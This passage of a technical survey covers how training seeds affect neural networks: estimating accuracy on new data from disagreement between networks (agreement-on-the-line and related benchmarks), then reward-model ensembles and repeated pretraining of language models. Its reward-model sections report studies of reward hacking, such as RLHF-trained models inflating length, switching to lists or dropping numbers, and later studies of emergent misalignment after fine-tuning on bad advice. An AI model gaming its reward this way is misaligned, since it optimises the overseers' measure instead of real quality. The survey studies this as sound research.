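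Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and gave each one 11 different choices between two objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. With 1,000 test mazes, chance variation between mazes is less than two percentage points, which is too small to explain this preference. However, they searched the results in several ways for unusual agents, so they were likely to find some. One case in 512 also leaves the true rate very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If the rate is 1 in 512, an experiment with fifty seeds has a 91% chance of including no such agent.

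## Using disagreement between networks to estimate accuracy on new data

A hospital that wants to use a trained classifier usually has plenty of its own scans but few that an expert has labelled. Without labels it can't measure accuracy, but it can run several independently trained networks on the scans and count how often they disagree. If disagreement rises and falls with error, the hospital can use it to estimate accuracy.

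### When disagreement equals error

If two networks each misclassify a fraction ε of the inputs, the fraction they disagree on can range from zero, if they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, if their mistakes never overlap. Nakkiran and Bansal noticed in 2020 that networks trained on separate datasets usually disagree on about ε of the inputs. Jiang and colleagues found almost the same for networks trained on the same data with different seeds. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, networks with different initial weights had an average error of 33.7%, and pairs of them disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. Across many variations of the training procedure, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers also had similar error and disagreement, at about 10% and 10.7%.

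The explanation that Jiang and colleagues give depends on *calibration*. Take a task with two classes and group the inputs by the share q of networks that choose class one. The networks are calibrated if a share q of the inputs in each group really belong to class one. For example, among the inputs that 90% of the networks assign to class one, 90% should belong to it. A randomly chosen network can then be wrong in two ways. The label is class one, with probability q, and the network chooses class two, with probability 1 − q. Or the label is class two, with probability 1 − q, and the network chooses class one, with probability q. So

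expected error = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

This is also the probability that two randomly chosen networks disagree. In a calibrated group, the label behaves like the answer of one more network from the same population, so a network differs from the label as often as it differs from another network. Since error and disagreement are equal in every group, they are equal over the whole dataset.

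The equality holds on average over many networks and many inputs. Jiang and colleagues could not explain why a single pair of networks usually comes so close to it. They proved that, with any number of classes, the average gap between error and disagreement can't exceed a certain measure of miscalibration. The limit is loose. In the CIFAR-10 experiment it was 9.8 percentage points, while the actual gap was 3.0.

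### When the networks share their mistakes

Now suppose that the label is class one with probability r instead of q. The expected error becomes r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q, and subtracting the disagreement leaves

error − disagreement = (q − r)(2q − 1)

If 90% of the networks choose class one on each input but only 60% of the inputs belong to it, two networks disagree on an average of 18% of the inputs, and the average network gets 42% wrong. If all of them always choose class one, they never disagree, whatever their error. The 100 copies of BERT came close to this on passive sentences. They were wrong 99% of the time, so two copies could have disagreed on at most about 2% of the sentences on average.

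The equality fails for those networks even on familiar sentences, where they erred more than twice as often as they disagreed. Examples that all 100 networks got wrong raise the error much more than the disagreement. ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet also disagree less often than they err. Zhuang and colleagues measured a disagreement of about 15%, while the fifty networks in D'Amour and colleagues' study got 24% of the images wrong. In the main experiments of Jiang and colleagues, all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, which may partly explain why the equality held so well there.

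Kirsch and Gal (2022) objected in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the theory is circular. Calibration on one dataset does not guarantee calibration on another, so relying on the equality requires checking calibration on the new data. That check requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the published version of their paper.

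Kirsch and Gal also showed that calibration does not carry over to new data in practice. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten kinds of object. Calibration was worse on the new images. On both datasets, it also worsened as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, where an estimate of error matters most.

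Jiang and colleagues had themselves tested whether disagreement equals test error when the data change, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The equality held approximately for pre-trained networks, except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or on sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Without labels, a user could not have told these three cases from the others.

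Any method that estimates accuracy without labels, including one based on disagreement, has to assume something about how the labels relate to the inputs. If every label in a two-class test set were reversed, the networks' predictions and their disagreement would stay the same, but an accuracy of 90% would become 10%.

Even so, error rose almost linearly with disagreement in Kirsch and Gal's experiments, although calibration did not explain why. A method that relied on such a linear relationship would not need error and disagreement to be equal.

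### Accuracy-on-the-line

In 2021, Miller and colleagues plotted the OOD accuracy of many classifiers against their ID accuracy. The classifiers differed in design, size and training, so their ID accuracies covered a wide range. For many kinds of new data, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, a pattern known as *accuracy-on-the-line*.

The line is straight only on a stretched scale. Let Φ⁻¹(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. An accuracy of 50% then becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This *probit* scale spreads out high accuracies, where a gain of one percentage point can remove a large part of the remaining errors. In these units,

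Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Someone who knows a and b can predict a classifier's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. But finding them this way requires testing at least a few classifiers on labelled OOD data.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the slope a and intercept b without OOD labels. For each pair of networks, they plotted how often the two agreed on OOD inputs against how often they agreed on ID inputs. These points lay on a line when the accuracies did, and not otherwise. When both were linear, the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

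This pattern appeared on more than 20 kinds of new data. For CIFAR-10.1, a set of images collected to imitate CIFAR-10, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, while the agreement line had 0.857 and −0.205.

The calibration argument cannot explain the match, because the two networks in a pair can have different designs and their agreement does not have to equal their accuracy. Accuracy-on-the-line does not imply the match either. The accuracies of random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods also fall on a line, but their agreements either form no line or form a different one from the accuracies.

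The simpler of the two procedures that Baek and colleagues propose, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Collect at least three networks and measure each one's accuracy on labelled ID data.
2. For every pair, measure the agreement on ID data and on unlabelled OOD data.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a straight line through them, which gives a and b.
4. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they are scattered, the estimates are not trustworthy.
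5. Put each network's ID accuracy into the equation and convert the result back to a percentage.

For a network with an ID accuracy of 90% (1.28 on the probit scale), the agreement line for CIFAR-10.1 gives 0.857 × 1.28 − 0.205 = 0.89, or an estimated accuracy of about 81.4%. The accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 80.6%, so the estimate is less than one percentage point too high. The two lines differ more on CIFAR-10.2, a similar but harder set. For the same network, the agreement line gives 80.2% and the accuracy line gives 75.7%.

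The second procedure, ALine-D, also uses the OOD agreements of the particular networks being assessed. For each pair, it takes the agreement on OOD data and corrects it by the difference between accuracy and agreement on ID data. On the probit scale,

average OOD accuracy of the pair = OOD agreement + a × (average ID accuracy of the pair − ID agreement)

Suppose two networks are each 90% accurate on ID data and agree on 92% of it. If they agree on 84% of the CIFAR-10.1 images, the formula gives an average accuracy of about 81%. If they agree on only 82%, it gives about 79%. Each pair of networks gives one such equation, and solving the equations together gives an estimate of each network's accuracy.

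### How large the errors are

The main alternative in the comparison, average thresholded confidence, needs only one network. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ID inputs above it equals the network's ID accuracy, then estimates OOD accuracy as the share of OOD inputs above the same threshold. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points. "Plain agreement" estimates accuracy as the agreement between networks, based on the work of Jiang and colleagues. The R² column shows how closely the agreements fitted a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

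| New data | R² | ALine-D | Thresholded confidence | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images, new years and regions | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam, new wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

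Where the line fits well, its estimates are only slightly better than those from thresholded confidence. The improvement comes mostly from inaccurate networks, whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Using the agreement rate itself as the estimate is clearly worse, which confirms that agreement cannot safely be assumed to equal accuracy on new data.

On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, all these methods make large errors. Baek and colleagues point out that users can at least tell from the low R² that the estimates may be unreliable, a check the rival methods lack. Their claim that ALine-D still beats earlier methods on both datasets is not quite right, because on iWildCam it did not beat averaging the network's confidence, which had an error of 4.5 points.

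Training many networks takes a lot of compute, so Baek and colleagues also tried the method on checkpoints from a single training run. Their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

None of this helps much in predicting the spread between seeds. ALine-S gives the same estimate to any two networks with the same ID accuracy. The 100 copies of BERT had nearly equal MNLI accuracies, so with a slope of one, their estimates for any OOD test would differ by two points at most. Their actual accuracies on subject-object swaps differed by as much as 66 points.

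ALine-D uses the networks' OOD agreements, so it might tell such networks apart, but it would probably rank the best ones near the bottom on the swaps. On a two-class question, a network's agreement with the others shows only how close it is to the majority. The majority was wrong on the swaps, so the best networks probably agreed with the others least.

### The source of randomness

Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, worked out when the line should appear for a type of network simple enough to analyse exactly. The network has a single hidden layer of fixed random weights, like those D'Amour and colleagues analysed. Its inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution whose variances and correlations differ between the training data and the new data. Its outputs are numbers instead of classes, so disagreement is the average squared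 difference between two networks' outputs.

Lee and colleagues compared networks with hidden layers of different widths. Whether their disagreements fall on a line depends on what the two networks in a pair have in common:

| The two networks share | Disagreement on old and new data |
|---|---|
| Neither random weights nor training data | Lies on a line |
| Training data only | Lies on a line |
| Random weights only | Does not lie on a line |

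These results hold when there are more hidden units than training examples and no penalty on large weights. Adding a penalty makes the lines in the first two rows approximate. With fewer hidden units than training examples, the lines disappear. The setup in the middle row is the closest to changing the seed.

In the first two cases, the disagreement line has the same slope as the error line, as Baek and colleagues had found, but the intercepts can differ. For networks trained on the same data, the disagreement line passes through the origin, while the error line in general does not. As the hidden layer grows without limit, two such networks become identical, so their disagreement falls to zero even if they still make errors.

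Lee and colleagues then applied the same simple model to real images. The disagreements lay on a line for all three datasets, but the errors showed no clear line on two of them, Camelyon17 and corrupted images from a smaller version of ImageNet. They attribute this to a change in how the labels depend on the inputs, which cannot affect disagreement. This weakens the check in step 4, because agreement can closely follow a line even when accuracy doesn't. The check may be more reliable for deep networks, since in Baek and colleagues' experiments neither agreement nor accuracy followed a clear line on Camelyon17.

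The source of randomness also mattered for *foundation models*, which are large networks pre-trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to particular tasks. Light fine-tuning changes such a model little, so its fine-tuned copies may agree on new data almost as often as on familiar data, however much their accuracy falls. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making the copies differ: a new random starting point for the final classifier, a new order of the training examples, and a different random tenth of the training data.

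Only the random classifiers reliably produced an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. With the other two sources, the agreement line lay too close to the diagonal, where OOD and ID agreement are equal, so estimates based on it missed part of the fall in accuracy. The table gives the average error of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score.

| Task and new data | Random classifier | New data order | Different data |
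|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, corrupted images | 14.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| Question answering, Amazon reviews | 6.3 | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| Question answering, Reddit posts | 3.5 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| Natural language inference, another dataset | 11.7 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

For networks trained from scratch, by contrast, the source of randomness made little difference. A plausible reason is that long training amplifies any small difference, as Summers and Dinneen saw, while light fine-tuning is too brief to do so. The gap between the sources was largest when the pre-trained weights stayed frozen, and it narrowed when fine-tuning changed the whole network.

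The paper also combined fine-tuned copies of several language models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. All of them fell on the same line, and this improved the estimates. On Amazon reviews, ALine-D's error was 3.6%, against 24.4% for thresholded confidence. Results for images were mixed, and on ImageNet-V2 ALine-D was off by 8.4%, against 3.0% for thresholded confidence. The comparison leaves out datasets on which the agreements fitted a line poorly, as the method requires, so these errors apply only to datasets that pass the method's own check. The method failed for pre-trained models that had not been fine-tuned.

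### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

When networks with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, people have reason to choose the one with the best ID accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for cases where that choice is wrong. They started with the ten Camelyon17 networks whose accuracy at unseen hospitals varied widely from seed to seed. They retrained each network's final layer with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

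Among the classifiers built on any one of these networks, ID and OOD accuracy usually moved in opposite directions. Training the final layer for longer raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The retraining seeds made little difference, so on Camelyon17 the pattern comes mainly from training time. Teney and colleagues then used a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. Over the wider range this produced, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

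They also explain why earlier studies missed the decline. Pooling the ten original networks and keeping only the classifiers trained for ten passes produces a vertical band of points, with similar ID accuracies but widely scattered OOD accuracies. This band looks like ordinary underspecification and does not show the trade-off within each network.

Teney and colleagues found inverse relations between ID and OOD accuracy, of varying strength, in four of five other datasets. Two of the clearest were in a set of research papers to be sorted by subject, with test papers from later years, and a set of bird photographs in which the background usually indicates the type of bird. In both, ID and OOD accuracy varied considerably across seeds, training times and methods, and the networks with the best ID accuracy did not have the best OOD accuracy. The copies of BERT may be another case, since Juneja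 and colleagues found that the ones that avoided the constituent shortcut tended to have lower ID accuracy.

The bird photographs suggest how this happens. A network that uses the background gains ID accuracy as long as the background matches the bird, and loses OOD accuracy when it doesn't. Teney and colleagues call this *misspecification*. The training objective then favours the solution with lower OOD accuracy, as it did with the ink detectors, rather than leaving the choice open.

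Errors in the training labels can have a similar effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on a version of a satellite image dataset in which the region partly predicted the label. With correct labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. When half of the labels were subject to random changes and the networks fitted the training set perfectly, including the errors, networks with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. When training stopped before a perfect fit, the relation was positive, but weaker than with correct labels.

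The proposed explanation is that a network can memorise a wrong label only by using details that have nothing to do with the class. Those details do little harm on similar images, but they can all change at once in new data. In a simple linear version of the problem, adding training examples, some of them mislabelled, kept raising ID accuracy while OOD accuracy fell.

*Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) tested whether declines in OOD accuracy can be predicted during training. It trained small networks to classify handwritten digits in images with a coloured pixel that revealed the answer. A separate predictor used only training-side measurements from the previous 100 steps, such as the loss and the network's confidence, to predict whether a lasting drop in accuracy on images without the pixel would begin within the next 200 steps. It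 was right 74% of the time on new runs, compared with 50% for guessing, but only 58% of the time on networks of another design.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence for agreement-on-the-line came from a limited set of image datasets. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten label-free methods on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained networks. For each dataset they measured how well a method ranked the networks, with 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed one. They counted a method as effective above 0.7. Agreement-on-the-line passed on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method, but its results varied enormously:

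| New data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruption | 0.991 |
| ObjectNet | 0.973 |
| iWildCam, new wildlife cameras | 0.508 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.162 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays of women who are ill | −0.530 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | −0.637 |

On the last two, a user who followed the method would tend to pick the worse networks. Camelyon17 is also the dataset on which ALine-D made the smallest errors of any method Baek and colleagues compared. Both results can be true because estimates can be about right on average and still rank the networks in the wrong order.

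Yu and colleagues trace many of the failures to misleading correlations in the training data. Most of the blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women, so networks learn to confidently classify men as not blond. To test this explanation, the researchers ranked networks separately on each kind of object in another dataset, which also narrows the data but introduces no misleading correlation. Agreement ranked the networks nearly as well as it did on the whole dataset, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.92.

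The benchmark therefore supports using agreement for corrupted images and new versions of familiar datasets. It gives little support where networks are likely to share a shortcut, which may well be the case for medical images. On most datasets, it also mixes networks of different designs, with at most five seeds for each combination of design and pre-training. Ranking networks that differ only in their seeds is a separate and probably harder problem, because ID accuracy is then almost no help.

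One response is to use information from outside the networks under test. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a network's own outputs become unreliable for estimating performance once the data have changed, so it adds guidance from a separate foundation model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by measuring how improbable one model's answer is according to a second model. On general-knowledge and mathematics questions, this measure detected wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did, and it can catch errors that the first model makes with confidence.

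Users of large language models have also begun to rely on agreement, usually between models from different companies. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), three models inferred people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. Ranking the settings by agreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98. Accuracy levels are harder to estimate than rankings. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) compares two estimators that need no labels. Both ranked a group of language models almost perfectly but overestimated every model's accuracy, by 10 points on average for one and 14 for the other. Overestimates are expected if the models share some of their mistakes.

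*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) contains a small example of such a shared mistake. Four models reported which way the symbols on eye-test charts pointed. The models' agreement with the majority and their accuracy had a correlation of 0.998. But all four tended to answer "right". On a chart where every symbol pointed right, that tendency alone would produce both high agreement and high accuracy.

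Shared tendencies may also be growing. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares which sentences of a document language models and human readers pick out. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. Agreement between models and readers also rose, but only to the level of agreement between two readers. The task has no single right answer, so these figures do not measure accuracy, but they suggest that the same rate of agreement may indicate lower accuracy among newer models than among older ones.

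## Reward models and language models trained from different seeds

Mistakes that several networks share can be especially harmful when developers use one network's judgements to train another. Many language models are trained partly this way. A *reward model* scores their answers, and training pushes them towards answers with high scores.

### How a reward model works

To build a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then fine-tune a language model to output a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer y₂ to answer y₁ is

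σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) instead changes the language model's weights to maximise

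average score − λ × KL

where KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose each score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. On average, error then makes up half of the top-scoring answer's lead over a typical answer, for any n. RLHF can exploit the reward model's errors more, because the language model can learn to write kinds of answers that hardly occur in the preference data, where training has not corrected those errors. *Reward hacking* means raising the score through such errors instead of through better answers. As optimisation raises the score, the reward model's inputs can move further from its training distribution.

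### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models with similar in-distribution accuracy still agree on optimised answers. They pretrained Google's language model T5 from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights. Each seed determined the initial weights and which part of the pretraining text the model saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

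On held-out data, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 25 reward models ranged from 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. The largest models for Reddit summaries, for example, had a mean accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

Eisenstein and colleagues then used one reward model to pick the best of n answers and scored that answer with the others. The table gives the average scores for the largest reward models.

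| Task | Typical answer | Chosen answer, by the reward model that chose it | By others from the same pretraining run | By others from different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 0.59 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |

For Reddit summaries, about 89% of the apparent gain remained when reward models from the same pretraining run scored them, but only 76% remained when the reward models came from different runs. For the smallest reward models, the figures were 94% and 80%, so agreement did not increase with model size.

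The 76% is also nearly the same for every n from 2 to 64. One would expect this if the errors were equally independent on all answers, as in the bell-curve example. The best-of-n scores therefore show that separate pretraining runs lead to different errors, but not that the errors diverge further as selection gets stronger.

The RLHF results are better evidence of that. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt at intervals during training on Reddit summaries and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings agreed less as training went on, particularly when the penalty was weak and when the two reward models came from different pretraining runs. Some of this decline may have a simpler cause, since even small errors can change the order of the five answers if RLHF makes them more alike.

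### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. But the formula for preferences depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes nothing in training, and two reward models may use different zero points. That would make the median or the minimum of their scores meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

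One study compared single reward models with two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a *pretraining ensemble* came from different pretraining runs. The members of a *fine-tuning ensemble* shared one pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Each single model or ensemble was used to choose one of 64 Reddit summaries. A larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% when a fine-tuning ensemble did and 90.0% when a pretraining ensemble did.

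The differences were larger in RLHF. The next table shows the average score the larger reward model gave to assistant replies after training with the smallest reward models. The ensembles averaged the scores of these smallest models.

| Penalty λ | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

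With a single reward model, weakening the penalty made the replies steadily worse. With the pretraining ensemble, the replies first improved, and their later decline was much smaller. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it could share some of their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used another language model, PaLM 2, as the judge, they found more reward hacking.

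### Mistakes that all the reward models shared

Even the pretraining ensembles did not prevent some clear cases of reward hacking:

- The assistant began to format its replies as lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly half of the replies after RLHF.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passages they copied from the post. In the preference data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
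- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors.

In each case, training with the ensemble led to the same habit as training with its individual members. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that RLHF moves answers far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. As with the ink detectors, measuring disagreement between the models does not reveal these shared errors.

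Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic about ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, but they used preferences from a larger reward model instead of people. This set-up can miss errors that come from the way people judge answers.

Using entirely different models does not solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, using the average judgement of four models from different families as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from such results that using different seeds, or even different models, does not guarantee different errors once optimisation has searched for the ones they share.

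### Language models pretrained more than once

Three public collections let researchers compare separately pretrained language models without paying to pretrain them. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated the pretraining of BERT. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for Pythia, a family of models that generate text. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, varied the pretraining data as well.

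| Collection | Pretraining runs | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 | 110 million |
| PolyPythias | 10 at each of 5 sizes | 14 million to 410 million |
| DataDecide | 3 for each of 25 data mixtures at 14 sizes | 4 million to 1 billion |

In all three, the seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the data.

Researchers who fine-tuned one BERT 100 times expected that repeating the pretraining would add to the variation, and results from the MultiBERTs confirm this. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of the 25 MultiBERTs five times on natural language inference. The table shows how often pairs of the resulting networks disagreed.

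| Test sentences | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| HANS, all sentences | 7.8% | 11.9% |
| HANS, only where the shortcuts fail | 11.7% | 18.1% |

Sellam and colleagues stress that the gap between the columns is widest on the HANS exceptions, where mean accuracy also varied by nearly 20 points between pretraining runs. In relative terms, however, a new pretraining run raises disagreement by about 55% on both MNLI and those exceptions. It seems to increase disagreement everywhere, and the gap is wider on unfamiliar sentences because models already disagree more on them.

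Gender bias also varied between pretrained copies of BERT. Sellam and colleagues trained networks to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how far their answers followed gender stereotypes about occupations. Over 25 fine-tuning runs per copy, the mean bias score was 0.37 for networks built on one copy and 0.57 for those built on another. Someone who tested only one copy could have mistaken its bias for a fixed property of BERT.

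In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) looked for reversible transformations that turn one MultiBERT's representations into another's, and found closer matches in shallow layers than in deep ones. The stitching experiments on the 100 copies of BERT also found that the lower layers were compatible, but those networks shared their pretraining.

### Similar accuracy, different answers

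Van der Wal and colleagues tested their models on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning. Accuracy at each size was generally consistent across seeds. They compared individual answers using a version of kappa based on whether two models choose the same option. Kappa was about 0.5 for fully trained models. If chance agreement is 25%, as with four equally popular options, two such models give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

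Early in pretraining, when the models could hardly answer the questions, their agreement was higher, with a kappa of about 0.7. It fell as their accuracy rose. Van der Wal and colleagues think the models all began by choosing the same wrong answers.

Two of the 50 runs had sudden jumps in the loss and lower final accuracy. Both were at the largest size, but this is only weak evidence that larger models are less stable, because two failures would fall at the same size 18% of the time even if every size were equally prone to failure.

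In DataDecide, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs with 1 billion weights reached two percentage points for some data mixtures. Each mixture had three runs, so each estimate of the standard deviation has an error of about 52%, and the collection is better for finding patterns across its 25 mixtures than for measuring the spread of any one. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 models and found that which prompts a model refuses depended more on its pretraining run than on its data.

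### How much does fine-tuning leave to chance?

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) separates the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. In its first experiment, seven pretraining seeds, chosen to range from very good to bad generalisation after fine-tuning, were each fine-tuned with 14 seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in generalisation, though choosing such different seeds probably inflated this figure. In a second experiment, with 43 random pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds for each, the share was 73.6%.

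The paper also fine-tunes 266 pretraining runs from the point where each had reached the same loss on held-out data. They still generalised very differently, so the better seeds' advantage was not simply that they had learned more by the end of pretraining. As with underspecification in general, the pretraining loss could not be used to tell which runs would generalise better.

Another experiment mixed the initial weights and data orders of ten seeds. A seed's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders (r = −0.12), or how well its data order did with other initial weights (r = 0.02). This counts against the idea that some initial weights are winning lottery tickets, which Zhou, Alon and colleagues raised for networks that add numbers. With only ten seeds, though, the true correlation for initial weights could be from about −0.7 to 0.55.

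Fine-tuning seeds can still have large effects, as they did in the six speech recognisers of Ginjala and colleagues.

Some fine-tuned traits also vary much more than others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, all three runs of a model with 35 billion weights reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and averaged between 132 and 152 words. But the share of questions they failed to answer in the required form ranged from 3% to 41%. The paper reports that changing the seed made more difference than any tested change to the data or training procedure.

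### Misaligned answers to unrelated prompts

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on correct or incorrect advice in several fields, such as health. Only the models trained on incorrect advice gave misaligned answers well outside those fields. The paper plots each of the three seeds per dataset separately, which shows that the effect does not depend on a single run.

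However, three seeds are too few to show how often the effect fails to appear. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also uses three seeds but reports only their mean, so readers cannot see how much the results differ between seeds.

Differences between datasets are hard to interpret without repeated runs. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned one model each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. On 168 unrelated prompts with eight answers each, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the models' answers were misaligned, respectively. Random sampling of the answers adds at most about 1.3 points of standard error to each rate, so it does not explain why the financial model's rate was higher, but variation between fine-tuning seeds might.

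*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight types of misaligned behaviour and finds that models with nearly identical overall rates of misalignment can differ substantially in which types they show. These models resemble networks A, B and C, which had equal scores but answered different questions correctly.

### Comparing models whose answers vary

Language models normally sample their answers, so comparing one answer from each of two models would not separate lasting differences from chance variation. A better method is to sample several answers to each prompt from both models, calculate the share that show the trait being measured, and correlate the two models' shares across prompts.

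Chance still lowers the correlation, because a rate based on a few answers is only an estimate. Let model a's observed rate on a prompt be its true rate plus sampling noise. Its *reliability* is

ρₐ = variance of the true rates / variance of the observed rates

where both variances are taken across prompts. Noise in one model's answers is independent of noise in the other's, so it leaves the covariance between the models unchanged on average. But it increases both variances, and a correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of their product. The observed correlation r is therefore about √(ρₐρ_b) times the true one. Charles Spearman published the correction in 1904:

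corrected correlation = r / √(ρₐρ_b)

If the observed correlation is 0.72 and both reliabilities are 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.72/0.9 = 0.80.

One can estimate a model's reliability by splitting its answers to each prompt in half, calculating the rates in each half and correlating them. The correlation understates the reliability of the full set because each half has fewer answers. If the correlation is h, the reliability of the full set is 2h/(1 + h), so a correlation of 0.82 gives a reliability of 0.90.

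The correction can be large. Suppose a model's true rates have a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts. With eight answers per prompt, the reliability is only 0.65, so two models with identical true rates would have an observed correlation of about 0.65. With 20 answers per prompt, the correlation would be about 0.82.

When the reliabilities are low, errors in estimating them can make the corrected correlation unstable, and it may even exceed 1. A high correlation also does not measure how often the trait appears. If one model gave misaligned answers exactly half as often as another on every prompt, their true rates would have a correlation of 1. The average rates therefore need reporting too.

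### What repeated pretraining costs

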